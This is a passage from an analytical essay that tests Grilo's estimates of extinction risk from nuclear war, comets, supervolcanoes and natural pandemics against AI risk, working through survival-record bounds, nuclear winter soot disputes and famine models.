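The other repair is to compare nuclear war with asteroids and comets by risk per dollar already spent. If the world spent $150 million a year on asteroids and comets, a figure chosen only for illustration, nuclear war would lead by a factor of 10. If it spent the same amount on both, the factor would be 270. The factor would pass 884 only if asteroid and comet spending exceeded $13 billion a year.

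Both repairs leave Grilo's ordering intact, so the mismatch isn't enough to reject his conclusion. Errors in his risk estimates are a greater threat to it. His AI estimate would have to be about 68,000 times too high for the gap between AI and nuclear war to shrink to a factor of 884, the gap between nuclear war and asteroids. But his nuclear estimate would have to be only 260 times too low for the two gaps to be equal, at about 230,000 each, because a higher nuclear risk narrows the first gap and widens the second. If nuclear risk were higher still, the natural-over-nuclear case would be the weaker one. A 260-fold error is plausible, since the two figures Grilo averages to get his nuclear estimate differ by a factor of about 8,700.

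### How long the benefits last

Grilo divides the full cost of the shelters by the risk they would remove in one year. Shelters that stayed ready for 50 years would remove about 50 times as much risk for the same money, plus upkeep. Counting all 50 years would bring the 884 down to about 18.

That would be unfair to the lobbying campaign, however, because arms limits last too. Tan assumes, from the history of American and Russian treaties, a 2% chance each year that an agreement breaks down, which gives it an average life of 50 years. Allowing for both:

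*adjusted ratio = 884 × years the arms limits last ÷ years the shelters stay ready*

If both last 50 years, the ratio is 884 again. It is 442 if the shelters last 100 years and 4,420 if they are obsolete after 10. So using annual risk makes the 884 less certain, but doesn't clearly make it too high or too low.

The projects also differ greatly in size. Tan prices the whole lobbying campaign at $17.6 million, about a ten-thousandth of the shelters' $182 billion cost. At the rate Grilo assumes, spending $182 billion on lobbying would remove 164% of nuclear extinction risk. That is impossible, so his rate can hold only for early spending, before returns diminish.

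As a result, the 884 doesn't describe a choice that any one donor is likely to face. A foundation with $5 million could pay for much of the lobbying campaign, but it couldn't fund a small fraction of the shelters and expect the same fraction of the benefit, since half-designed shelters may save nobody. A government with $200 billion could pay for the entire campaign and still have more than 99.9% of its money left for shelters. A fairer comparison for the foundation would use a small project against natural risks, such as early research on shelter design, but Grilo doesn't estimate the cost of one.

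### Shelters that protect against other risks

Grilo warns readers not to conclude from the figure of 884 that lobbying is better than shelters, because shelters would also reduce other risks, including nuclear war. He doesn't estimate by how much, so the shares of nuclear risk in this table are illustrative. His other figures are unchanged.

| Share of nuclear extinction risk the shelters also remove | Lobbying's advantage over shelters | Part of the shelters' benefit that comes from nuclear war |
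|---|---|---|
| None | 884 | None |
| 0.5% | about 240 | 73% |
| 5% | about 32 | 96% |
| 50% | about 3 | 99.6% |

Shelters that halved nuclear extinction risk as well as comet risk would almost close the gap.

Whether comet shelters could do that depends on which kind the money buys. *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction* (Salotti, 2023) describes an impact that boils the oceans and leaves the surface uninhabitable for years or decades. The best shelters would grow their own food, make their own spare parts and have two backups for every system. A simpler type would rely on stored supplies and last perhaps two or three years. Nuclear winter would be much milder than such an impact. In the climate study that Grilo relies on, the worst food shortages come in the second and third years, so even the simpler type might keep a small population alive through them.

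But people would have several years' warning of a comet, whereas they might have only half an hour's warning of a nuclear war. Salotti expects people to build the shelters after astronomers spot the comet, and doubts that anyone could work out the best specifications in time. Money spent beforehand on designs and tests would help with that problem, but it would do little for people in a nuclear war unless it also paid for shelters that were finished and stocked before the war, in places likely to escape attack.

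More fundamentally, the caveat is a good argument for shelters but gives almost no reason to put natural risk ahead of nuclear risk. In the bottom row of the table, 99.6% of the benefit comes from protection against nuclear war, so a donor who paid for shelters on those grounds would be funding a project against nuclear war that also helped slightly with comets.

### How firm the 884 is

The lobbying estimate is less stable than a discount to 1% suggests. Tan estimated a 1.5% chance that all three governments would agree. This was a weighted average of 17%, based on the record of past arms treaties, and 0.0000021%, the product of separate guesses for each country. In a comment on the report, David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, pointed out that an ordinary average of numbers so far apart depends almost entirely on the larger one. He suggested a geometric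 mean, which averages their orders of magnitude.

In March 2024, two weeks after publishing his own post, Grilo calculated that a geometric mean with the same weights gives a chance of success of about 1 in 11 million, some 170,000 times lower than 1.5%. If that correction replaced his hundredfold discount, the 884 would fall to about 0.5, and shelters would be twice as good as lobbying even if they protected people only from comets. Tan broadly accepted the point about averages and called the report out of date.

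The 0.5 isn't reliable either. Multiplying the three countries' chances treats their decisions as independent, but Denkenberger noted that agreement by one government would probably make the others more willing. And if lobbying really were that unpromising, a fair comparison would represent nuclear work with the next-best project instead. Still, changing how one analyst averaged two guesses moved the ratio by a factor of about 1,700. The 884 could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the order of lobbying and shelters, which is roughly what Grilo needs for his claim that the natural-over-nuclear case is stronger.

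Grilo gives several reasons to think the 59.8 million is also too high, including that he expects AI risk to become much less neglected over the next few decades. But growth in spending alone couldn't close the gap, because the world would have to spend nearly $8 trillion a year on AI safety to bring 59.8 million down to 884.

His concession about indirect effects matters more. Preventing a nuclear war may also prevent some of the later disasters that Shulman worries about, such as the release of bioweapons or a permanent dictatorship. Grilo therefore guesses that the best AI grants are much less than 59.8 million times as cost-effective as the best nuclear ones, but doesn't give a lower figure. He replies that a donor who cares about those later disasters should work on them directly, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to prevent deaths in a nuclear war were also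 the best way to prevent a dictatorship. That is a fair reason to doubt most existing nuclear grants, which funders chose mainly to limit immediate damage. It is a weaker reason to doubt a project chosen because it prevents large wars altogether. These indirect effects would weaken Grilo's claim both by narrowing AI's lead over nuclear war and by widening nuclear war's lead over comets.

He also accepts that an adviser with no preferred cause may sensibly recommend nuclear projects to clients who won't fund AI work. The money might otherwise go somewhere less useful, and a client who starts with nuclear risk may later become interested in AI. Neither the 59.8 million nor the 884 affects that advice, because the client has already ruled out AI work.

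## How likely natural events are to end humanity

Grilo's case for natural over nuclear risk depends on how small natural risk is. Researchers can estimate natural risk from how long humans have survived or by adding up the risks from individual hazards. The survival record gives only an upper limit, which is about 20 million times the total risk that Grilo's figures imply for comets and supervolcanoes.

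### The survival record

Suppose natural events had a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. By the earlier formula, *e*^(−*rT*), the chance of surviving that long would be *e*^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. Either humans have been extraordinarily lucky or the yearly risk is lower than 1 in 10,000.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this reasoning to set an upper limit on natural risk, which falls as the record of survival gets longer. They compare each possible rate with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million a year. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 makes 200,000 years of survival ten times less likely than the negligible rate does, so they conclude the true risk is likely to be lower. A yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000 makes it a million times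 less likely, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high.

| Where the record starts | Years survived | Yearly risk likely below | Almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
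| The first members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

"Likely" here describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Someone who started out thinking every rate equally plausible would end up with a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000, and that chance would be smaller if they had started out favouring low rates. The figure for the genus also assumes that people today face no more natural risk than ancestors who lived up to 2 million years ago.

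The ceiling on natural extinction risk covers all natural causes, including ones nobody has thought of, but it holds only if the danger has stayed constant or fallen. It doesn't apply to the risk from nuclear weapons. It may also leave out new ways an old hazard could do harm, such as a government mistaking a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliating.

### Survivorship bias

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so anyone who checks the record will find that their species has survived, however dangerous its history. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) give an extreme example in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Even if some disaster sterilised the average part of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone left to study the question would live in a very lucky part.

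Tegmark and Bostrom get round the problem by using the age of the universe when Earth formed. If disasters that sterilise planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a habitable planet less often than about once in a billion years. Their limit doesn't cover disasters that kill every human but leave other life to recover, so it is little help in estimating the risk from most eruptions and impacts.

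Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for the bias in human history. They suppose that a new human species must reach some milestone, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, the milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, and the bias is small. Even if the milestone would normally take billions of years, the likely ceiling rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

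This is because a high extinction rate leaves only the species that reached the milestone quickly. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and the milestone normally takes a million years. The few species that reach it will take about 1,000 years on average, so they should find a record of about 1,000 years rather than 200,000. Much the same happens if the milestone becomes more likely over time or takes several steps, unless reaching it early is almost impossible.

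The bound fails if the milestone takes a fixed time. If it always takes 190,000 years, every species that can study its past will have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Only the last 10,000 years would then count as evidence, and the likely ceiling on the risk would rise to about 1 in 4,300 a year. If the milestone takes the full 200,000 years, the record provides no evidence about the risk.

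Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human development was too uneven to have followed a fixed timetable. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence against an exact timetable, though early art doesn't show that science could have arrived just as early.

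Other mammals provide better evidence, because most of them could have died out and people would still be here to study the question. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a given species. If the natural risk to humans were 1 in 4,300 a year, humans would be about 130 times as likely to die out as a mammal species at that rate.

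### Asteroids and comets

Salotti counts only impacts by objects about 100 kilometres wide, because an impact of that size would release enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. He estimates that 1.5 comets of this size have orbits that cross Earth's, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that a comet has a 2.4 × 10^-9 chance of hitting Earth on each pass. For the next hundred years, that gives:

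*1.5 × (100 ÷ 165,000) × 2.4 × 10^-9 = 2.2 × 10^-12*

The 1.5 is the least certain number. Salotti gets it by estimating how many giant comets have arrived since the solar system formed and assuming that all of them are still there. He thinks his results could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

He treats the extinction risk from giant asteroids as negligible because people would usually have centuries of warning, enough time to settle Mars. He assumes the same for Centaurs, icy bodies from the outer solar system, although he estimates a chance of up to 6.9 × 10^-12 that a giant one will hit Earth in the next century. Counting every such impact as an extinction would only about quadruple his total.

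The 100-kilometre cutoff matters far more. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, 2025) reports that an object about 10 kilometres wide remains the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. Salotti leaves out impacts of that size because he expects some places on Earth to remain safe. An anonymous reviewer of Grilo's nuclear post disagreed, guessing that comets wider than 10 kilometres are 500 times as common as those wider than 100 and have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Those guesses would make the risk 100 times as high.

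Another check comes from Ord's book, which puts the chance that an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres hits Earth in the next century below 1 in 150 million. Grilo interprets Ord as giving about the same chance for comets. Together, these estimates imply a yearly chance of impact of at most about 1.3 × 10^-10. The extinction risk also depends on how deadly such an impact would be.

| Chance that a 10 km impact kills everyone | Yearly extinction risk | Compared with Grilo's nuclear figure |
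|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^-13 | 44 times lower |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 4.4 times lower |
| 4.4% | 5.9 × 10^-12 | Equal |
| 20% | 2.7 × 10^-11 | 4.5 times higher |

For the extinction risk from asteroids and comets to be as low as the figure Grilo takes from Salotti, a 10-kilometre impact would need to have about a 1 in 6,000 chance or less of killing everyone. That seems too confident. Some mammals survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, without tools or stored food. This is a good reason to expect some people to survive another one, but it doesn't justify odds of 6,000 to 1. If the chance of killing everyone were 4.4% or more, asteroids and comets would be at least as great an extinction risk as nuclear war, by Grilo's estimate of the nuclear risk.

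Ord's estimate of 1 in a million per century looks too high as a measure of extinction risk. It is 75 times the chance of any impact by an object wider than 10 kilometres, so most of the estimated risk must come from smaller objects. Now that surveys have tracked nearly all asteroids wider than a kilometre, Ord puts the chance that one will hit Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. About 12% of those impacts would have to cause existential catastrophes to produce his estimate. It is hard to believe that so many would cause extinction, since some researchers doubt that a one-kilometre asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe.

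### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcanic eruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an older estimate of one eruption every 1.1 million years and a newer estimate of one every 17,000 years. If the newer estimate is right, the genus *Homo* has lived through about 118 of them. If each had carried a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 11.

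The survival record is therefore evidence that such eruptions are less than 2% likely to kill everyone, but we can't use it to tell whether the chance is 1% or one in a billion. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century implies that about 1.7% of them would be existential catastrophes, which is close to the 2% upper limit for extinction.

The Toba eruption, the most severe of the past 2 million years, gives more direct evidence. Archaeologists have found signs that human settlement in South Africa and northern India continued through the eruption. Most great ape species also show no population crash at the time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have had one. The evidence from apes is especially useful because survivorship bias hardly affects it.

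Much of the remaining dispute is about how far an eruption can cool the planet. Sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight. More sulphur makes the droplets larger, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the air sooner. Nobody has measured the droplets from any eruption bigger than Pinatubo in 1991, so researchers have to estimate their size for larger eruptions.

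Estimates of the global cooling from such eruptions have ranged from about 2°C to more than 8°C. Timmreck, Graf and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Aerosol size confines climate response to volcanic super-eruptions* that Toba cooled the world by at most 3.5°C, a third of earlier estimates, though some continental regions could have cooled by 12°C.

McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, traced most of this disagreement to droplet size. When they gave their model the droplet sizes from earlier studies, it produced similar temperatures. They then simulated the 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia and found that only large droplets matched the modest cooling recorded in tree rings. They extended the trend from Pinatubo and Samalas to larger eruptions and concluded that cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C, however much sulphur an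 eruption releases. They called cooling beyond 5°C "highly unlikely".

The largest eruption in the study's models released about 17 times as much sulphur dioxide as Samalas, which is a long way to extend a trend based on two eruptions. In Younger's coverage of the research for NASA, Luis Millán, an atmospheric scientist who didn't work on the study, called for a comprehensive comparison of models.

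Grilo uses the study to estimate the yearly extinction risk from supervolcanoes:

*1 in 74,000 × 0.25% × 1 in a million = 3.38 × 10^-14*

The three numbers are the yearly chance of an eruption worse than Toba, the chance that it cools the planet by at least 5°C, and the chance that such cooling kills everyone. The 0.25% chance of cooling is a 5% chance that the study misjudged the droplets from Pinatubo multiplied by a 5% chance that it misjudged those from Samalas. If the same mistake affected both, the chance of cooling could be as high as 5%, which would make the extinction risk 20 times as high. The 1 in a million chance that the cooling kills everyone is even less reliable, because Grilo takes it from the yearly extinction risk of a typical mammal species, which doesn't measure how people would cope with a volcanic winter.

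A volcanologist commenting on Grilo's post, *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, agreed that an eruption alone is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but thought it unscientific to put a number on the risk based on one new paper. Tree rings appear to show more than 1.5°C of cooling after an eruption around the year 540, and a supervolcano may erupt in bursts over several years, which would change the size of the droplets. Grilo replied that his estimate already used 5°C rather than 1.5°C. He also argued that extinction is less likely if an eruption can cause it only in combination with other disasters, because more things have to go wrong.

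Ord's figure is about 30 million times Grilo's, perhaps partly because Ord includes permanent collapse. If all the risk came from eruptions as large as Toba, Ord's figure would imply that about 7% of them are existential catastrophes, while Grilo's would imply that about 1 in 400 million causes extinction. The evidence from Toba makes 7% look too high, but nobody understands volcanic cooling, or how people would respond to it, well enough to justify 1 in 400 million.

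Grilo's estimate also leaves out the vast floods of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions. These floods happen once every 20 to 30 million years. If even 1 in 3,000 of them ended humanity, their average yearly risk would exceed Grilo's nuclear figure. Their risk over the next few decades is much lower than that average, because none is under way and they unfold slowly.

### Natural pandemics

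Humanity's survival record is a weaker guide to pandemics than to eruptions or impacts, but it still shows roughly what a high estimate would require. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have raised the risk to at least 14 times the upper limit implied by our species' past survival, or 870 times the limit implied by the survival of the genus Homo.

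The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population. To cause extinction, a disease would have to be even deadlier and reach almost every isolated community, so a natural pandemic is very unlikely to do it alone.

Still, even a ten-thousandth of Ord's estimate for natural pandemics would exceed Grilo's nuclear figure. An analyst could therefore reverse the order of natural and nuclear risk just by counting pandemics as natural.

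### Why the ceiling can't settle the ranking

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly risks. Of the natural figures below, only the ceiling includes pandemics, and it covers diseases only to the extent that they have not become more dangerous.

| Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Likely ceiling from the genus *Homo* | 1.1 × 10^-6 |
| Ord's total for natural existential risk | 1 × 10^-6 |
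| Grilo's nuclear extinction risk | 5.9 × 10^-12 |
| Grilo's supervolcano extinction risk | 3.4 × 10^-14 |
| Comet extinction risk, from Salotti | 2.2 × 10^-14 |

Ord's total and the much lower hazard estimates are all below the upper limit, so humanity's survival is not enough to determine which is right, or to establish that natural risk is below Grilo's nuclear figure. Establishing the latter to the same standard of evidence as the 1 in 870,000 figure would take a survival record of about 390 billion years, roughly 28 times the age of the universe.

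The ceiling on natural risk is more useful when the nuclear estimate is higher. Ord's estimate is about 1 in 100,000 a year, almost nine times the likely ceiling for the genus. If nuclear extinction risk were that high, the survival record would be good evidence that natural risk is lower.

Grilo's estimate for nuclear war is so low that even very unlikely natural hazards matter by comparison. Ord's estimate for stellar explosions, for example, works out at 10^-11 a year, which is higher than Grilo's figure.

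### The typical mammal

Grilo's estimates also have a consistency problem. He bases both his AI and his supervolcano estimates on a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. But the most obvious use of that figure is as a prior for natural extinction, since natural causes ended most of the species in the fossil record. That would make natural risk about 170,000 times his estimate of nuclear risk.

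The best reply is that modern humans are much harder to wipe out than a typical mammal. Grilo argues that natural disasters threaten people far less than they threaten other animals, whereas advanced AI could be like a new species that humans have had no chance to adapt to. This is a fair reason to use the mammal prior for AI but not for asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also note that humans' large population, wide range and varied diet protect them from extinction. Large bodies and long generations sometimes go with a higher risk, but they probably matter little for a species that can farm and store food.

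Intelligence and tools weren't enough to protect earlier humans from extinction. The typical species in the human family lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, and species in the family seem to have gone extinct faster than mammal species usually do. Most of the extra protection modern humans have must therefore come from how numerous, widespread and technologically capable people have become more recently.

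That protection doesn't have to reduce every cause of extinction by a factor of 170,000. Many mammals died out because of competition or slow changes in their habitat, which threaten people much less today, so sudden global disasters are a better comparison. Five mass extinctions in the past 541 million years each killed at least three-quarters of species. A typical species therefore has about a 1 in 140 million chance each year of dying out in a mass extinction, which is far below 1 in a million but still more than 1,000 times Grilo's nuclear figure.

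The long-run natural risk is lower than Grilo's estimate for nuclear war only if humanity's chance of dying out in another such event is less than about 1 in 1,600. The chance may well be that low, because people live on every continent and can store food, and some of these events unfolded slowly enough to give people time to adapt. But if it is 1 in 100, the natural risk is about 16 times Grilo's estimate.

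## How likely nuclear war is to end humanity

Grilo estimates the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 169 billion a year, which is the average of two figures. One is based on the steps of a nuclear war, from the first explosion to the resulting deaths from hunger, and the other is extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars.

The first figure is the product of three probabilities:

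*1.31% × 4.22% × 1 in a million = 5.53 × 10^-10*

The estimate multiplies three probabilities: a 1.31% chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, a 4.22% chance that the world can then no longer produce enough food for everyone, and a 1 in a million chance that such a shortage kills every human. The result is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. Most of the science concerns the 4.22%, because a shortage on that scale requires the war to grow, cities to burn and their soot to reach the stratosphere.

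### The first explosion

Grilo takes the 1.31% from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In January 2024 the combined forecast was a 29% chance of a nuclear detonation in war before 2050, which is 1.31% a year if the risk stays constant. The historical rate is similar but adds little support. Nuclear weapons were used in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, or 1.27%, but that year was 1945, when only one country had the bomb and its enemy couldn't retaliate in kind.

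The danger may well have grown since January 2024, and New START has lapsed in that time. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that almost all nuclear-armed countries are modernising or expanding their arsenals, and the United States expects to keep its new Sentinel missile in service until about 2075. Ross dates the rise in danger to the 2017 crisis between the United States and North Korea. Since then, relations between the United States and China have worsened, Russia has invaded Ukraine, Israel has fought in several countries at once, and India and Pakistan have repeatedly clashed on their border.

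If these events have doubled the chance of nuclear use, Grilo's annual extinction risk of 5.53 × 10^-10 would also double, but it would still be tiny. Even if somebody were certain to use a nuclear weapon every year, the risk would rise only 76-fold, to about 1 in 24 million a year. The estimates for the two later steps could be wrong by a much larger factor.

### How far the war spreads

Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no record of what happens after the first explosion. Nuclear-armed countries seem less likely than others to let minor clashes grow into wars, but that evidence covers only the period before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. In February 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000 if a nuclear attack killed anyone before 2050. The curve Grilo fits to those two numbers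 has an average of about 350 detonations.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that Congress ordered, describes four plausible cases: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, and wars between major powers with 400 and 2,000. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. The National Academies assume that each side would fire only half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter other enemies. That is reasonable for planning, but extinction risk depends mostly on wars that go much worse than planners expect.

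The amount of soot depends on the targets as well as the number of detonations, because a missile silo surrounded by fields produces much less soot than a city. Grilo again uses Metaculus forecasts, which imply that on average about 35% of detonations would be aimed at cities and other civilian targets, though the range is very wide. In practice, civilian and military targets are hard to separate. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear policy, points out that American plans against military targets also cover political leaders and the industries that sustain a war, many of them in or near cities.

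Grilo's simulation draws the number of detonations independently of the share aimed at cities. But leaders would probably have stopped sparing cities by the time a war reached thousands of detonations. If so, the simulation underestimates the chance of the worst wars.

### Whether the soot rises high enough

Burning cities can cool the planet only if their smoke rises high enough to stay up. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most smoke out within about a week. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so particles there can last for years. It begins about 7 kilometres up at the poles and as high as 20 kilometres at the equator. Soot can climb higher after the fire because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot with it.

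Researchers have seen that last effect in nature. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, the National Academies report. There is much less evidence from burning cities. The firestorm that followed the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9–12 kilometres, roughly where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. A nuclear explosion over a city doesn't always produce a firestorm. The atomic bomb started one in Hiroshima, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because Nagasaki had less to burn and hills shielded parts of it from the heat.

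The idea of nuclear winter dates from 1983, when five scientists, including Brian Toon and Carl Sagan, calculated that a war between the superpowers could darken and freeze much of the Earth for months. Interest faded when the Cold War ended but revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues calculated that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) found that most studies since then had also predicted global effects from a small nuclear war. The exception came from Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The group simulated a burning city and found that the effect on the climate would be negligible.

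After some adjustments, Grilo compares the two groups' results by how much soot reaches the stratosphere for each kiloton of explosive power used on a city. The estimate is about 2,150 tonnes based on Toon's studies and about 32 tonnes, or 68 times less, based on Reisner's.

Reisner's group made some assumptions that favour more soot. For instance, it assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel would turn into soot and that flying embers would easily start new fires. It therefore considered its results an upper limit for the amount of fuel it had assumed. The two main remaining disagreements are over how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke rises.

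A study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests how both could matter. Wagman and colleagues (2020) found that weak fires, with smoke reaching only 2 to 4 kilometres, had a negligible effect on the climate, and that the effect grew as fires became more intense. More fuel sent the smoke higher, and so did humid air, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. Strong winds kept the smoke lower. The same bomb could therefore affect the climate much more in a dense city on a calm, humid day than in a sprawling suburb on a windy day.

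Ross attributes much of the dispute to where scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly don't, and Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine. That is a good reason to check the Los Alamos simulation independently, but it isn't evidence that the simulation is wrong. The Livermore results also don't fit the division well, because some show negligible cooling and others show serious cooling.

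Neither group has persuaded the other. Robock (2025) repeats the warning about nuclear winter in *Earth in Flames*, a book he wrote with Toon. The National Academies concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere, but understand much less about how cities would burn. The Academies didn't run any models of their own or say which group was right. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

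Grilo also avoids choosing between the groups, by using a range of soot values wide enough to make both estimates plausible. The range includes values far above Toon's, which raise the average to 13% above Toon's figure. His method therefore doesn't bias the calculation towards a mild nuclear winter.

### From soot to famine

To turn soot into hunger, Grilo uses a study by Xia and colleagues (2022), who modelled how crops and fisheries would respond to different amounts. In the second year after a war that put 47 teragrams (Tg, or millions of tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere, the world could still provide 2,380 kilocalories per person per day. After 150 Tg it could provide only 1,080, slightly less than a person burns at rest. Grilo draws a straight line between these two points and finds where it crosses 1,910 kilocalories, which he treats as the minimum people need:

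*47 + (150 − 47) × (2,380 − 1,910) ÷ (2,380 − 1,080) = 84 Tg*

All these numbers are based on the assumptions that everyone gets an equal share of food, that people eat the crops they now feed to livestock, and that households waste nothing. Grilo doesn't expect people to behave this well, but he uses these assumptions to stand in for everything else people might do that the study leaves out, such as planting hardier crops, turning pasture into fields or making food in factories.

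If countries stopped trading food, the threshold would be only about 10 Tg, because some would go hungry while others had food to spare. The number of warheads needed to reach either threshold depends on which side of the soot dispute is right. The table's first and last rows use Grilo's average of 121 kilotons per warhead. The middle row uses the largest war in Xia and colleagues' study, in which 4,400 detonations produce 150 Tg of soot.

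| Soot per warhead | Warheads needed for a global shortage (84 Tg) | Warheads needed for a shortage without trade (10 Tg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 Tg (from Reisner's group) | 22,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.034 Tg (from Xia and colleagues) | 2,500 | 290 |
| 0.26 Tg (from Toon's group) | 320 | 40 |

If Reisner's group is right, the world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't cause a global shortage even if every one hit a city. At the middle rate, causing one would take a bigger war than the largest the National Academies describe, with every warhead aimed at a city. A few hundred warheads could cause one only at the highest rate.

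The gap between the last two rows suggests that Grilo's simulation produces too much soot in its largest wars. In the simulation, the thousandth warhead starts as large a fire as the first, even though the densest city centres would already have burned by then.

The 4.22% is the share of simulated wars that produce more than 84 Tg of soot. The share would be roughly 10% if Grilo had used only the figure from Toon's group, and zero if he had used only the figure from Reisner's group. Settling the soot dispute could therefore raise his extinction estimate by a factor of two or three at most, or it could remove most of the known route from nuclear war to extinction.

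Grilo's extinction estimate is tiny because he thinks some people would almost certainly survive even a nuclear war that left the world unable to feed everyone. The risk of such a war is much higher. Multiplying his probabilities for the first two steps gives a 1 in 1,800 chance each year, or about 1.4% by 2050. Famine is more likely still if trade stops, because less soot would then be enough to cause it.

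### The last survivors

As with volcanic cooling, Grilo takes the 1 in a million chance of extinction from the million-year lifespan of a typical mammal species. A commenter on his nuclear post objected that a species' lifespan gives its chance of dying out in an ordinary year, whereas the calculation requires the chance of dying out in a year when food has run short. The commenter added that if humans face a 1 in a million risk both normally and after a nuclear war, the war adds no risk.

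Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals. In 2010, for example, humans produced about 3,500 kilocalories of food per person per day. He thinks only a global food shortage would make them as vulnerable as a typical mammal.

This answers the claim that nuclear war would add no risk, but not the main objection, which is that a typical mammal species isn't usually facing a sudden collapse in its food supply. Suppose a mammal species faces such a collapse once every 10,000 years on average, and these collapses cause half of all extinctions. Each collapse would then carry a 0.5% chance of extinction, 5,000 times Grilo's figure, even though the species still lasted a million years on average. Humans are far more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, so 0.5% is probably much too high for them. But the example shows that an average lifespan of a million years doesn't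 imply a 1 in a million chance of dying out in a famine.

The better argument for a low estimate is geographical. Xia and colleagues project that Australia's output of major crops and marine fish in the second year would be 36% above normal after 47 Tg of soot and 24% above normal after 150 Tg. Every target in the National Academies' scenarios is in the Northern Hemisphere. Unequal sharing of food would make the famine deadlier for most people but extinction less likely. If everyone received an equal 1,080 kilocalories a day, everyone would slowly starve, but countries with a surplus are unlikely to share it so evenly.

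Survivors would also live in many separate places, so one local disaster couldn't kill them all. In a RAND assessment of catastrophic risks, Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to pose a risk of human extinction, although they don't focus on probabilities.

The main reason for caution is that the food models leave a lot out. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, and Australian farmers might lose the imported fuel, machinery and fertiliser they depend on. The National Academies found that most research on crops and ecosystems concerns gradual warming, so it is little help in predicting the effects of abrupt cooling. Their review also excludes radioactive fallout. Grilo says his 1 in a million allows for causes nobody has thought of, but a number taken from the lifespan of mammals can't show how large that allowance should be. The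 calculation also covers only near-term extinction, not a political or social collapse that leads to extinction much later.

Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 climate studies, guessed that a war producing 150 Tg of soot would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of causing extinction. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure. Grilo considers the two compatible because 84 Tg would leave much more food than 150 Tg. But his last step has to cover every war that produces at least 84 Tg, including those that produce 150 Tg or more. Oman's guess is therefore closer to the number Grilo needs than Grilo acknowledges.

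The next table keeps Grilo's first two steps and changes only the last.

| Chance that a global food shortage kills everyone | Yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Grilo) | 5.5 × 10^-10 |
| 1 in 100,000 (Oman's lower guess) | 5.5 × 10^-9 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Oman's higher guess) | 5.5 × 10^-8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5 × 10^-7 |
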